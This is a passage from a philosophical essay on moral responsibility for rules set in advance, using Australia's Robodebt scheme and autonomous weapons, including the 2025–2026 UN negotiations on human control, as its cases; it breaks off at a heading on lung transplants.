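Philosophers who spell out the epistemic condition on responsibility usually ask whether the person knew what she was doing, what it might lead to, what made it wrong, and what she could have done instead. An official who approves averaging knows that she is approving a formula, and presumably knows that the department could ask for payslips instead. She may not realise that many recipients have uneven earnings and will get false debts, or she may realise this but not know that the law forbids raising a debt on such evidence. In the second case she has much less of an excuse, because she already knows that innocent people will have to pay.

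A person can also know something without thinking about it at the time. The official surely knows that students work more in the holidays, even if she doesn't think of it while reading the proposal. Philosophers disagree about whether such knowledge is enough for blame.

The law of negligence offers a useful limit on how much she should be expected to foresee. It requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact course of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in with one of the lamps, which fell down the hole and caused an explosion that severely burned one of them. The workers couldn't reasonably have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords still held the Post Office liable because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a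 lamp.

By this standard, it is enough that a reasonable official would have expected some people to get demands for money they didn't owe. The official needn't have foreseen the woman with 13 fortnights of work, or that her old employer would be slow to find her payslips. The standard suits parameter-setting well, because people who set rules for strangers can often foresee kinds of harm but almost never individual victims.

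However, the standard depends on how broadly one describes the kind of harm. Beach writes that many documented deaths are connected to the assertion of a Robodebt, and the 2026 settlement covers people who suffered a psychiatric illness because of such a death. If the foreseeable harm was losing money to a false debt, these illnesses fall outside it. If it was the distress of a vulnerable person whom the state pursues for money she doesn't owe, the deaths are an extreme form of it, and the relatives' illnesses are at least closely connected. The broader description seems fairer when applied to a government that deducted money from people who depended on benefits, but the case law doesn't require it, and a settlement doesn't decide the question.

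Criminal law also distinguishes degrees of awareness. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, explains that in Britain a person is reckless only if she is aware of an unreasonable risk and decides to take it. Someone who creates a risk without realising it may be negligent but is not reckless. Courts sometimes treat a person who avoids learning what she suspects as if she knew it, which is called wilful blindness. Ashton also notes that the more obvious a consequence was, the harder it is to believe someone who denies foreseeing it.

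The same distinction shaped the Robodebt litigation. Murphy wrote in 2021 that the flaw in averaging "should have been obvious" to the senior officials and the minister, but he saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful. He said a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. After the Royal Commission, the applicants added a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew she was exceeding her powers or was recklessly indifferent to whether she was. The Commonwealth agreed to pay compensation for that claim too, but because the case settled, no court had to decide after a trial what each official had known.

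### Ignorance that is itself a fault

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its sight. He doesn't know this is dangerous, but he would have known if he had read his medical journal. Smith separates the harmful act, done in ignorance, from the earlier *benighting act* that left him ignorant, here his failure to read the journal. She asks whether, if he is to blame for that failure, he is also to blame for the harm.

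Human Services' requests for legal advice may have been benighting acts of this kind. If an official knew that the legality of averaging was in doubt and left that question out of the request, she was like the doctor who leaves the journal unopened. If she also suspected what the answer would be, her conduct was closer to wilful blindness. The officers whom Withnell misled were ignorant because of him, and their ignorance excuses them unless they had reason to doubt him.

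Luck makes it hard to say that blame for failing to check a scheme's legality carries over to the harm that follows. If two departments both neglect to ask whether their schemes are legal, one scheme may turn out to be lawful while the other produces hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts. The officials were equally careless, so one could argue that they are equally to blame for not asking and that nobody is to blame for the debts. But even if blame stops at the failure to ask, that failure is much worse when officials know their rule will cover many people, and they usually know how many. A clerk who doesn't check a letter risks one mistake, while an official who doesn't check the formula behind 400,000 letters risks the same mistake in all of them.

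Other philosophers think that ignorance excuses far more than this. Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), defend versions of a regress argument:

1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. People can't choose their beliefs at will, so she is to blame for her ignorance only if it came from something she did or failed to do earlier, and she is to blame for that.
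3. Either she knew that the earlier conduct was wrong or she didn't. If she didn't, step 1 applies to it as well.

The chain has to end in something she did while knowing it was wrong. Otherwise she isn't to blame for any of it.

Suppose an official at Human Services never asked about averaging because she sincerely believed that checking the law was Social Services' job. She is to blame only if she is to blame for this belief. If she picked it up from a careless supervisor and never saw any reason to question it, she may be blameless. The same may be true of the supervisor. Rosen adds that an outsider can rarely tell whether a wrongdoer acted against her own better judgement or had persuaded herself that it was fine, so he thinks we should seldom be confident in blaming anyone.

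The two acts of deception that the anti-corruption investigators found are the best candidates for a knowing wrong in this case, but even these might not meet Rosen's standard. The investigators found that Withnell and Wilson intended to mislead, but a person can do that while believing it is justified. Hundreds of thousands of people received unlawful debts, and if the regress argument is sound, perhaps nobody was to blame for any of them. Many philosophers would take that conclusion as a sign that one of the argument's premises is false.

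George Sher rejects the first premise. In *Who Knew?* (2009), he imagines Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. She gets caught up in a dispute there and forgets the dog. She never did anything she knew was wrong, yet most people would blame her. Sher thinks a person can be responsible if she had evidence that her conduct was wrong, someone in her position should have recognised this, and she failed to because of her own attitudes and traits. Randolph Clarke takes a similar view in *Omissions* (2014). Clarke thinks a man who promises to buy milk and forgets may be to blame simply because he fell below a standard he was able to meet.

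Their critics reply that nobody can notice something by deciding to notice it. Alessandra was aware of no reason to stop and think about the dog, and it seems harsh to blame her for not doing what never occurred to her. It's also unclear what "able to" means here, since she has a good memory in general but something prevented it from working that afternoon.

This reply is weaker when the person's job is to check. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *role-responsibility* for the tasks and duties that come with a position, and adds that it is only appropriate to assign someone tasks she can practically achieve. Looking for errors is part of the work of an official who designs a debt scheme, whether or not she already has doubts about it. The task was also achievable, since she could have taken a few hundred old files with payslips and compared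 the real fortnightly incomes with the averaged ones. Murphy thought it self-evident that the Commonwealth should make sure it had a legal basis before demanding money from people.

Some of the officials may not have seen the problem. In a passage reproduced by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia, the Royal Commission discusses internal legal advice on penalties. The advice appears to be based on the assumption that whenever averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income. The Commission remarked that the need for strong evidence before charging a penalty "seems not to have crossed anyone's mind". For Rosen, this failure to notice would excuse the officials unless it could be traced to a knowing wrong. On Sher's and Clarke's view, it is very nearly what the officials are to blame for. Their view fits public officials better, because a government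 that could use inattention as an excuse would have less reason to be careful.

### A test with probabilities

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, states conditions for moral responsibility that are precise enough to calculate with. An agent is responsible for an outcome if she had control over her action, the action caused the outcome, and she believed she could have avoided being responsible for the outcome by acting differently. Beckers assumes that agents have control over their actions, which is a weaker requirement than control over the results.

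For the causal condition, Beckers starts from the idea that a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together guarantee the effect. Averaging, uneven pay and missing payslips were together enough to give the woman a false debt, and the other two would not have been enough without averaging. He adds that there must be some alternative action that would not have led to the outcome by the same route.

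The third condition is circular as it stands, because it defines responsibility in terms of avoiding responsibility. Beckers replaces it with a comparison. Let Pr(O | a) be the agent's own estimate, before she acts, of how likely outcome O is if she does a. The condition holds if there was an alternative a′ for which

Pr(O | a) > Pr(O | a′).

It also holds if the two probabilities are equal but a was more likely than a′ to *cause* the outcome.

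Suppose an official knows nothing about individual recipients' cases but thinks each recipient has a 0.30 chance of getting a wrong debt if the department uses averaging and a 0.05 chance if it uses payslips (both numbers are invented). If she chooses averaging, she expects 300 wrong debts among 1,000 recipients instead of 50. Believing that averaging raises each recipient's risk is enough to meet the condition, so she meets it for every recipient who gets a wrong debt because of her choice, even though she didn't foresee that any particular one would.

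The choice of outcome O matters, though. If O is "at least one of these 100 people gets a wrong debt", and the errors are independent, its probability is 99.4 per cent with payslips and practically 100 per cent with averaging. Choosing averaging then seems to make almost no difference, although it causes about 25 extra false debts. Anyone judging whether a rule-maker made things worse should look at each person's risk or the expected number of victims, not at whether someone would have suffered anyway.

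Beckers added the clause about causing the outcome to deal with cases where several people do the same thing. Suppose two officials can each approve the scheme and one signature is enough. Each is certain that the other will sign, and both do. Neither thinks her signature makes wrong debts more likely, so neither would be responsible if raising the probability were the only test. Beckers considers that unacceptable. On his definition, both are responsible because signing was more likely than refusing to make each of them a cause of the debts, and neither can excuse herself by saying that someone else would have signed.

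Beckers's test is easy to meet, perhaps too easy. An official who used payslips would also meet it for the 5 per cent of recipients with wrong debts, because she could have sent no demands. So would a recipient who believed that sending her payslips would help but didn't get round to it. Beckers can accept these results because he treats responsibility as weaker than blame, which also depends on how bad the outcome was and how hard it would have been to avoid. Asking for payslips would have taken the department some staff time. A recipient who had lost touch with her employer might have found it impossible to get them, and she had no general duty to protect the government from its own calculation errors.

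### The decision to delegate

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, the philosopher Zoe Porter (2021) argues that responsibility traces back to the people who decided to delegate a task to a system, even though their knowledge and control were suspended afterwards. She is answering the claim that nobody can be responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do, because no human knows or controls enough. On her account, the people who delegated the task are responsible in the sense that the harm is attributable to them. They are also to blame if the purpose of delegating did not justify the risk they imposed on others.

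Her argument is easier to apply here because averaging doesn't learn, and anyone with a calculator can reproduce its results. Somebody decided that a formula would determine who seemed to owe money and that failing to respond would count against the recipient. Recovering overpayments is a legitimate purpose, but that doesn't mean it justified this risk, because the government could have recovered them with a method that made fewer mistakes.

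A person who delegates decisions about other people's money knows that the system will decide cases she never sees and that some of the decisions may be wrong. She accepts that risk on their behalf, which is a good reason to make her answer for the results. This answers a possible objection to Porter's view, that it makes people responsible for things they couldn't have expected. Beckers mentions a hotel guest who turns on a light and causes a short circuit. Nobody would hold the guest responsible, but unlike the person who delegates, she has no reason to think that she is imposing a risk on anyone.

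It can still be difficult to say who delegated. Officials designed the scheme, Cabinet approved it as a budget measure, and one official had misled others while they were preparing the submission. Porter allows several people to share responsibility, so ministers who approved the scheme can be among those responsible even if they relied on a false account of it. How much blame they deserve would depend on whether they had reason to ask more questions.

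### If the errors had come as a surprise

Suppose a careful official tests income averaging on 2,000 old files before the launch and finds that 5 per cent of the debts are wrong, the same rate as when debts are calculated from payslips. Her lawyers examine the method and approve it. Then employers replace many steady jobs with casual ones, for reasons nobody could have predicted, and averaging's error rate rises to 30 per cent.

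Her influence is as great as if she had expected all this, but she is no longer to blame for the increase. By Beckers's test she isn't even responsible for choosing averaging over payslips, since she thought each method equally likely to produce a wrong debt and to be its cause. She committed no benighting act and didn't overlook anything she should have noticed. On Porter's view the harm is still attributable to her, but she did nothing blameworthy if recovering overpayments justified a 5 per cent risk.

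The government would still have to give the money back. The class action included a claim of unjust enrichment, which concerns money that a defendant has no right to keep, whether or not anyone foresaw the error. The official's excuse would also last only until complaints and tribunal decisions began to arrive. She would then have reason to think that the error rate had changed, and keeping the rule would be a new decision made with better information.

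A second official launches the same scheme without testing anything, because she assumes averaging is as accurate as payslips. Beckers's formula gives the same result for her as for the careful official, since it uses the agent's own probabilities and theirs are identical. This is a serious weakness in the formula as a guide to blame. Beckers introduces the epistemic condition as roughly what an agent *should* have been able to foresee, but his definition includes only what the agent believed.

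One remedy is to replace her probabilities with those a reasonable official would have had. Another is to apply the formula to her earlier decision not to run a test. If she believed testing would make wrong debts less likely, she is responsible for the ones it would have prevented. The second remedy works for an official who skipped the test to save time, but not for one who never considered whether a test was needed. To hold that official responsible, one has to go back to Sher and Clarke and say that she should have thought of it.

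The Royal Commission's recommendation about documenting assumptions would help with officials who never consider whether averaging is accurate. An official who has to write down why she expects it to be accurate, and where the supporting data come from, will almost certainly notice if she has no data. If she then launches the scheme anyway, she knows the assumption is untested, and neither Zimmerman nor Rosen could excuse her on the ground that the question had never occurred to her.

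## Autonomous weapons: targets described in advance

An autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches a description people gave it beforehand. They choose what kind of object counts as a target, where and for how long the weapon may search, and how many times it may strike. After launch, its sensors determine what it hits and when. According to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026), the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike. Only some of these weapons use artificial intelligence.

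Like the officials behind Robodebt, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon sets a rule for people she doesn't know, and nobody has to approve each result before it takes effect. But she has more reason to get the rule right beforehand, because she can't undo a strike the way a government can refund money it took by mistake.

Suppose she wants to stop tanks from advancing through a valley. She launches an aircraft with three missiles and sets it to look for heavy tracked vehicles with their engines running, in a four-by-five-kilometre area, between two and four in the morning. If the aircraft works properly, it will strike at most three times, inside those 20 square kilometres, before four o'clock. She doesn't know which vehicles it will strike, or whether it will find any that match.

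She can't know which vehicles will drive into the valley, and she may not know how the weapon will treat them either. If it compares engine noise and size with fixed limits, an engineer can work out how it would treat any given vehicle, but perhaps nobody can if it uses a model trained on thousands of images. Either way, she has set bounds on what can happen, and the dispute about these weapons is largely about whether bounds can make up for not knowing what will happen inside them.

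### When nobody seems to be responsible

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines break the usual link between running a machine and answering for what it does. Manufacturers and operators are ordinarily held responsible for a machine because they can know how it will behave. If the machine keeps learning from its surroundings, they can no longer predict its behaviour, and Matthias thought it unfair to blame them for what they could neither predict nor control. Society would have to give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept cases where a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed.

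Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen, and a machine that really makes its own choices will do things its programmers never chose. The commander's orders influence such a machine but don't determine what it does. Punishing the machine would be pointless if it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks people can only fight a war justly if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

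The argument depends on how much the machine contributes. Sparrow's aircraft has reasons of its own for dropping the bombs, while the weapon in the valley only applies a profile. If it hits a bulldozer, it does so because bulldozers fit the profile, and one can ask who wrote the profile and who chose to use it there. Commanders already answer for long-range artillery that goes astray. The responsibility gap looks widest for machines that keep learning and narrowest for fixed rules. A trained model that no longer changes falls somewhere between, because it always responds to the same input in the same way, but nobody may be able to predict that response.

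### Tracking and tracing

In 2013 Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The phrase became popular long before anyone said exactly what it required. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a detailed theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that a person guides her action if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. For example, a driver guides her car in this sense if she would have braked had she seen a child in the road.

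Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea to machines by setting two conditions, which Wood (2026) quotes and criticises in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. These reasons include plain facts, such as that an object is a tank. *Tracing* requires that what the system does can be traced to one or more people who have a proper moral understanding of it.

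Suppose a tank crew in the valley stops, leaves the engine running and climbs out waving a white flag. The law of war protects soldiers who surrender, and a human gunner who saw the flag would have to hold fire. The weapon detects a heavy tracked vehicle with a running engine and strikes, so it fails to track a reason that ought to have stopped it. Tracing might still succeed, because the commander may know that the weapon can't recognise surrender. If she received the weapon yesterday with only a two-page manual, she may not know this, and tracing probably fails too.

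Robodebt failed at tracking too, since averaging ignored when people had earned their wages.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that autonomous weapons won't meet the tracking condition. They think the weapons can't follow the reasoning that international law requires, and aren't flexible enough to adjust to the many morally relevant features of a battlefield.

### Wood's defence of parameters

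Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks the tracking condition demands too much. He defends "off-the-loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or override after launch. In his view a person can have meaningful control over such a weapon through decisions she makes beforehand.

He starts with requiring human control over individual attacks, which he calls a ban in disguise. This would rule out missile defences and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire. Many of these work without a person approving each shot, and he thinks few people object to them. The requirement might even rule out an ordinary weapon that scatters several warheads, since whoever fires it can't foresee the exact conditions when each one lands.

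Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the *policy loop*, in which people define the rules a weapon will mechanically follow, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that a person must be in the policy loop but need not be in the firing loop. Setting parameters is part of the policy loop, so if Wood is right, setting them well is meaningful control.

Wood's main illustration is a thermostat. He sets his office to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and the thermostat adjusts the heating all day without further input from him. One day he expects a visit from a colleague who may fall ill if the room is too cold. Wood has a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat can't respond to it. He then imagines a more advanced thermostat that senses how warm he feels and uses machine learning to improve. If he wears a thick sweater on the day of the visit, the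 thermostat cools the room, which is bad for the colleague. Wood thinks he still controls the thermostat, even if he could change the setting only early that morning. He failed to meet an obligation, possibly because he forgot it.

The example shows that a device can be under someone's control without tracking all the relevant reasons, but it's less clear that the control is as good as it should be. Wood gets the temperature he set, but he would have set a different one if he had thought of his colleague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept that he controls the thermostat and still hold a machine that kills people to a higher standard.

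#### Tanks and bulldozers

Wood describes several ways to limit what a weapon can do. Some limits come from the weapon's equipment. A weapon that carries one grenade can't bring down a large building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Users can also choose when and where to use the weapon, program it to switch off after an hour, upload a list of markings it must not strike, and set a minimum confidence level for firing.

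Wood's most detailed case is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can reliably tell a tank from a car, but can't tell one from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. He thinks a responsible commander can still use it if she keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or sends it at night, when the farmers have gone home but the enemy's tanks are still out. If she must use it in mixed traffic, she can add a camera and require a match from every sensor. She might switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where a tank may barely register.

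Requiring sensors to agree helps most when they make different mistakes. If each of three sensors mistook one bulldozer in five for a tank, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong about only one bulldozer in 125. But radar, sound and vibration sensors all respond to the size, weight and noise that bulldozers share with tanks, so if one sensor mistakes a bulldozer for a tank, the others probably will too. A camera would be more useful, except in fog or smoke, because it responds to different features. To know which sensors to combine, the commander has to understand why each one fails, which she can't learn from a list of parameters.

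#### Shots fired into the air

Wood also considers a man who fires a gun blindly into the air. The man can't control where each bullet lands, but Wood says he plainly has control over his weapon and is using it with gross negligence. Wood argues that anyone who denies the man has control would have to say that a soldier loses control whenever the wind moves a bullet.

That reply seems too quick. A marksman can estimate the wind and allow for it, and the remaining error is usually small. The man firing into the air can do nothing to make a bullet miss a particular person. He controls whether he fires and influences who gets hurt, but he can't steer the bullets towards any aim. Wood accepts much of this, since he says that people never fully control outcomes, only the actions and processes they set in motion. So what Wood calls control is weaker than the ability to bring outcomes closer to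 one's aims. It is enough to make the man answerable, which is what Wood mainly wants to establish, but it doesn't show that the man directed the results.

Elsewhere Wood sets a stricter standard, saying that a weapon is under meaningful control if its user knows it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will bring about, and knows how to limit it. A careful commander who sends the anti-tank weapon out at night meets this standard, so he is a stronger example of control through parameters than the man with the gun, who doesn't seem to meet it unless foreseeing that bullets will come down somewhere nearby is enough.

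#### Extending the will or handing it over

Wood bases his positive account on a distinction between *will-extending* and *will-offloading* systems. A soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map, and sends a weapon that can do it, has extended his will. If the weapon hits a bulldozer by mistake, Wood thinks the soldier still had control, because he knew of the risk and took precautions. Wood compares this to throwing a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing, despite a small chance that civilians are inside.

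A person offloads her will when she lets a machine do her judging. Wood's example is software that recommends targets to an analyst. The analyst makes the final decision on every strike, but people tend to trust a computer's advice and look for evidence that confirms it, so she may approve whatever the software recommends. If she does, Wood thinks she isn't meaningfully controlling anything.

This comparison is the best part of his case. It shows that a human signature on each decision can give less control than a well-chosen rule, and a commander who spends a day studying the valley may direct events better than an analyst who approves a target every 20 seconds. But a commander can also offload her judgement when she sets parameters. If she accepts the manufacturer's default confidence threshold without asking what it does, or picks the search area that a program suggests, she defers to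 someone else's judgement just as the analyst does. Whether a weapon extends her will depends on how she arrived at the settings, and an investigator couldn't tell that from the settings alone.

Wood excludes weapons that learn in use because he thinks such learning would violate a crucial assumption, that people have ultimate control over the program. This fits awkwardly with his example of a clever thermostat, which uses machine learning to improve but stays under his control. If the thermostat keeps learning after he installs it, he needs to explain why learning in use removes control over a weapon but not over a thermostat. Perhaps he would say that the thermostat's possible mistakes are small and easy to foresee. In that case, the limits on what can go wrong preserve control, and a weapon that learned within very tight limits might also be acceptable.

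Even if a weapon's model is frozen before use so that it can't learn, engineers may still be unable to say how it will classify a vehicle they never tested. Wood accepts that opaque models make weapons less predictable. He argues that this may make the weapons unlawful, because the law of war requires attackers to limit their weapons' effects, but that the person who launches them still has control.

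### Limiting the harm and improving the aim

Wood is right that equipment, timing and target profiles all "narrow" the set of possible outcomes, but some only limit how much harm the weapon can do, while others make it more likely to hit the right target.

Suppose that six tanks and four bulldozers in the valley match the profile by day. At night three of the bulldozers stop work, which leaves six tanks and one bulldozer. The weapon can't tell tanks from bulldozers and strikes matching vehicles at random, never hitting the same one twice.

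| | Tanks hit, on average | Bulldozers hit, on average | Bulldozers hit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| By day, three strikes | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3 |
| By day, one strike | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| At night, three strikes | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

Allowing one strike instead of three cuts the average number of bulldozers hit by two-thirds and the number of tanks by the same proportion, so six strikes in ten hit a tank either way. Waiting until night raises that share to six in seven.

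In terms of expected steering, a limit on the number of strikes makes D smaller, while better timing raises p. This matters a great deal when mistakes are worse than successes are good. If hitting a bulldozer counts as three times as bad as hitting a tank is good, three strikes by day score 1.8 − 3 × 1.2, or −1.8. A single strike scores −0.6, which is less harmful but still harmful. Three strikes at night score about 1.3. (The law of war doesn't add up lives and tanks like this. It forbids attacks on civilians outright, and also forbids attacks on military targets if the expected harm to civilians is excessive.)

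The commander needs different knowledge for each choice. She can limit the weapon to one strike without knowing anything about the valley, and the limit holds whatever turns up. To know that night is better, she has to know when people drive bulldozers there. Her prediction is about totals, and it can be wrong, for example if a construction firm that is behind schedule works through the night.

Bounds can therefore replace prediction when the aim is to keep a disaster small, but not when the aim is to do more good than harm, because that depends on what is inside the bounds. Even then, bounds don't guarantee that a disaster will be small, because a limit of one strike doesn't limit the damage from that strike. The bulldozer might be parked beside a fuel depot or a house where a family is asleep. The commander would need to know something about the area to rule that out.

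Wood assumes that a commander forms an intention and the weapon carries it out. But the relevant reasons may leave several options open, so a system could respond to every reason it should and still do something that nobody had chosen. This problem is known as *reasons underdetermination* and is the subject of a 2025 paper on meaningful human control.

Suppose the weapon has one missile left and detects two tanks, one closer to the commander's own troops and the other further from the nearest village. She never considered whether protecting her troops or the village matters more, so the weapon fires at whichever tank its radar picked up first. Wood could reply that she wanted any tank destroyed and got what she wanted. That is a good answer if she is indifferent between the tanks, but not if she would have cared about the village had the question occurred to her. Hart makes the same point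 about rule-makers whose aims are indeterminate, but here no judge is present to settle the question when it comes up.

She can reduce the problem by ranking targets in advance. Working through imagined cases will show her some, but not all, of the questions she hasn't settled.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard argue that the responsibility gap can be closed if people accept responsibility for what these weapons do, provided that it is fair to attribute it to them. Because the weapons are unpredictable, accepting responsibility means taking what Taddeo and Blanchard call a *moral gambit*. People design or use the weapon hoping that nothing unforeseen will happen, and agree to answer for it if something does. Taddeo and Blanchard consider the gambit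 permissible for non-lethal weapons but not for lethal ones.

The gambit differs from the risk that Wood's commander takes with bulldozers, which she knows the weapon confuses with tanks. She can foresee that kind of mistake and do something about it. If the weapon instead fired at a school bus because of an unnoticed pattern in its training images, she could only say that she had agreed to answer for surprises. That agreement would give the victims' families someone to hold to account, but it wouldn't have helped anyone predict or limit what the weapon did. A promise to accept blame can therefore fill a gap in responsibility without giving anyone more control over the weapon.

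Still, the line between lethal and non-lethal weapons may be in the wrong place. A weapon that disables a power station may kill hospital patients, while one that can only hit a warship far out at sea may put very few civilians at risk. How much a weapon's effects could differ from what its operator expects seems to matter at least as much as what the weapon is for. Limits on time, area and number of strikes can reduce that possible difference.

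Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance*, denies that the gap exists. He thinks many people are usually responsible when an AI system does harm, and that the difficulty is dealing with so much responsibility in practice. Suppose the weapon kills a bulldozer driver. The engineers knew about the confusion, the procurement office may have rejected the camera to save money, and the commander may have launched by day because she was in a hurry. Any of them who didn't know of the danger may still be to blame for not knowing, and the others' responsibility doesn't excuse any of them.

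Kiener's account is more convincing than Sparrow's for weapons that follow a fixed profile, because the chain of human choices is easy to see. It's less convincing for an unexpected outcome that everyone had taken reasonable care to prevent. People could still owe an explanation and compensation, but it would be hard to find anyone who deserved blame. Abundant responsibility also doesn't imply much control. Five people may each have to answer for the driver's death although none of them could have predicted it, and perhaps a court would find it harder to punish any of them than if one person had been in charge.

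### What governments have agreed

States have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts worked on the elements of a possible agreement. The group uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood thinks this phrase replaced "meaningful human control" because some states found the older one too political.

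GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from December 2025, dealt directly with parameters. It described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It added that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. On this definition, a commander who describes a tank hasn't selected the particular tank that the weapon destroys.

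She may still control the weapon. Under the draft, states were to ensure that the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They were also to prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, for instance through machine learning during a mission. This is close to Wood's position, which also excludes learning during use.

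The draft was stricter than Wood about unpredictable effects. It prohibited the use of any such weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. A commander who allows only one strike has limited the effects, but she has hardly anticipated them if she has no idea what is in the valley. Wood would say she has control but may be breaking the law, while the draft treats anticipating the effects as part of the control that people need to have.

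#### Descriptions that stop being true

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, supported the main provisions, but its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

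The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how people use them. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may no longer be one by the time a weapon finds it.

This is a good argument about parameter-setting in general. A rule written in advance works only if its description still picks out the right things when it is applied. A tank will usually still be a tank in two hours, but a person's status can change in the second it takes to drop his rifle. The restriction wouldn't have saved the crew with the white flag, because their tank was military by nature and they had surrendered beside it. But it would confine these weapons to descriptions that go out of date slowly, which makes it more useful than a limit on the number of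 strikes.

#### The September report

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty, called it significantly watered down. The group says the report still characterises autonomous weapons, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that can't comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The final version leaves out design and development, drops ethical considerations, and no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

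Wood quotes an earlier draft from 2025 that required a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use. The December draft dropped these four terms and mentioned only effects that people could anticipate and control. By July 2026 the terms were back, and the ICRC urged states to keep them because they helped to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

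The point about target parameters remained, in a more precise form. Hours before the adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said how the group understood paragraph 25, which characterises the weapons. On that understanding, a weapon still counts as autonomous if people give it a category of targets and it determines which objects in that category to engage. He contrasted such a category with a specific group that the attack's planners have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. By this reading, a commander chooses the targets herself if she tells a weapon to attack the tank column she saw this morning, but not if she tells it to attack any tank in the valley.

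The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit probably survived too. It was in paragraph 32 of the July draft, and in the same transcript Turkey listed paragraph 32 among those states were about to accept as existing obligations. Turkey also said it reads paragraph 36(d) as allowing a weapon to act on its own within mission parameters a human has already authorised, so some version of the clause on changing those parameters seems to have remained.

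It is less clear how much of the detailed list of limits the states kept. When the chair presented the report a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that it specified how people exercise control and judgement, but he didn't go through the measures. He also mentioned a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood". He had explained this wording the day before the adoption, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He said that the text only requires that people be able to understand, because it is difficult to make sure that they do. A commander could meet that standard without having read the manual. Austria and Brazil regretted that the same revision removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons.

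#### The November conference

The treaty's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. They gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement finished by the end of 2026. About 100 countries supported binding rules (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

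Russia says that existing humanitarian law applies in full and sees no convincing case for new prohibitions. It accepts that human control is important, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It also thinks autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. ThePrint reported that the United States also argues that existing law is sufficient. US military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and calls for weapons that trained operators can readily understand, so the United States imposes something like a knowledge requirement on itself.

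Turkey joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the report created no new legal duties and shouldn't become the basis for a binding treaty. It added that references to human control don't require constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use. Wood would agree, and many states that want a treaty probably would too, since limits on area and duration would make little sense if a person had to direct the weapon throughout.

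The sharper disagreement is about who checks whether the limits are good enough. If each state chooses its own form of control, a commander's superiors will judge whether she knew enough about the valley, and they may not want to look closely at a strike that went wrong. A binding rule could give other governments a standard to hold them to, although it wouldn't guarantee that anyone enforced it. The ICRC said it regretted the outcome, and it still wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest.

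## Lung transplants: weights tested by simulation

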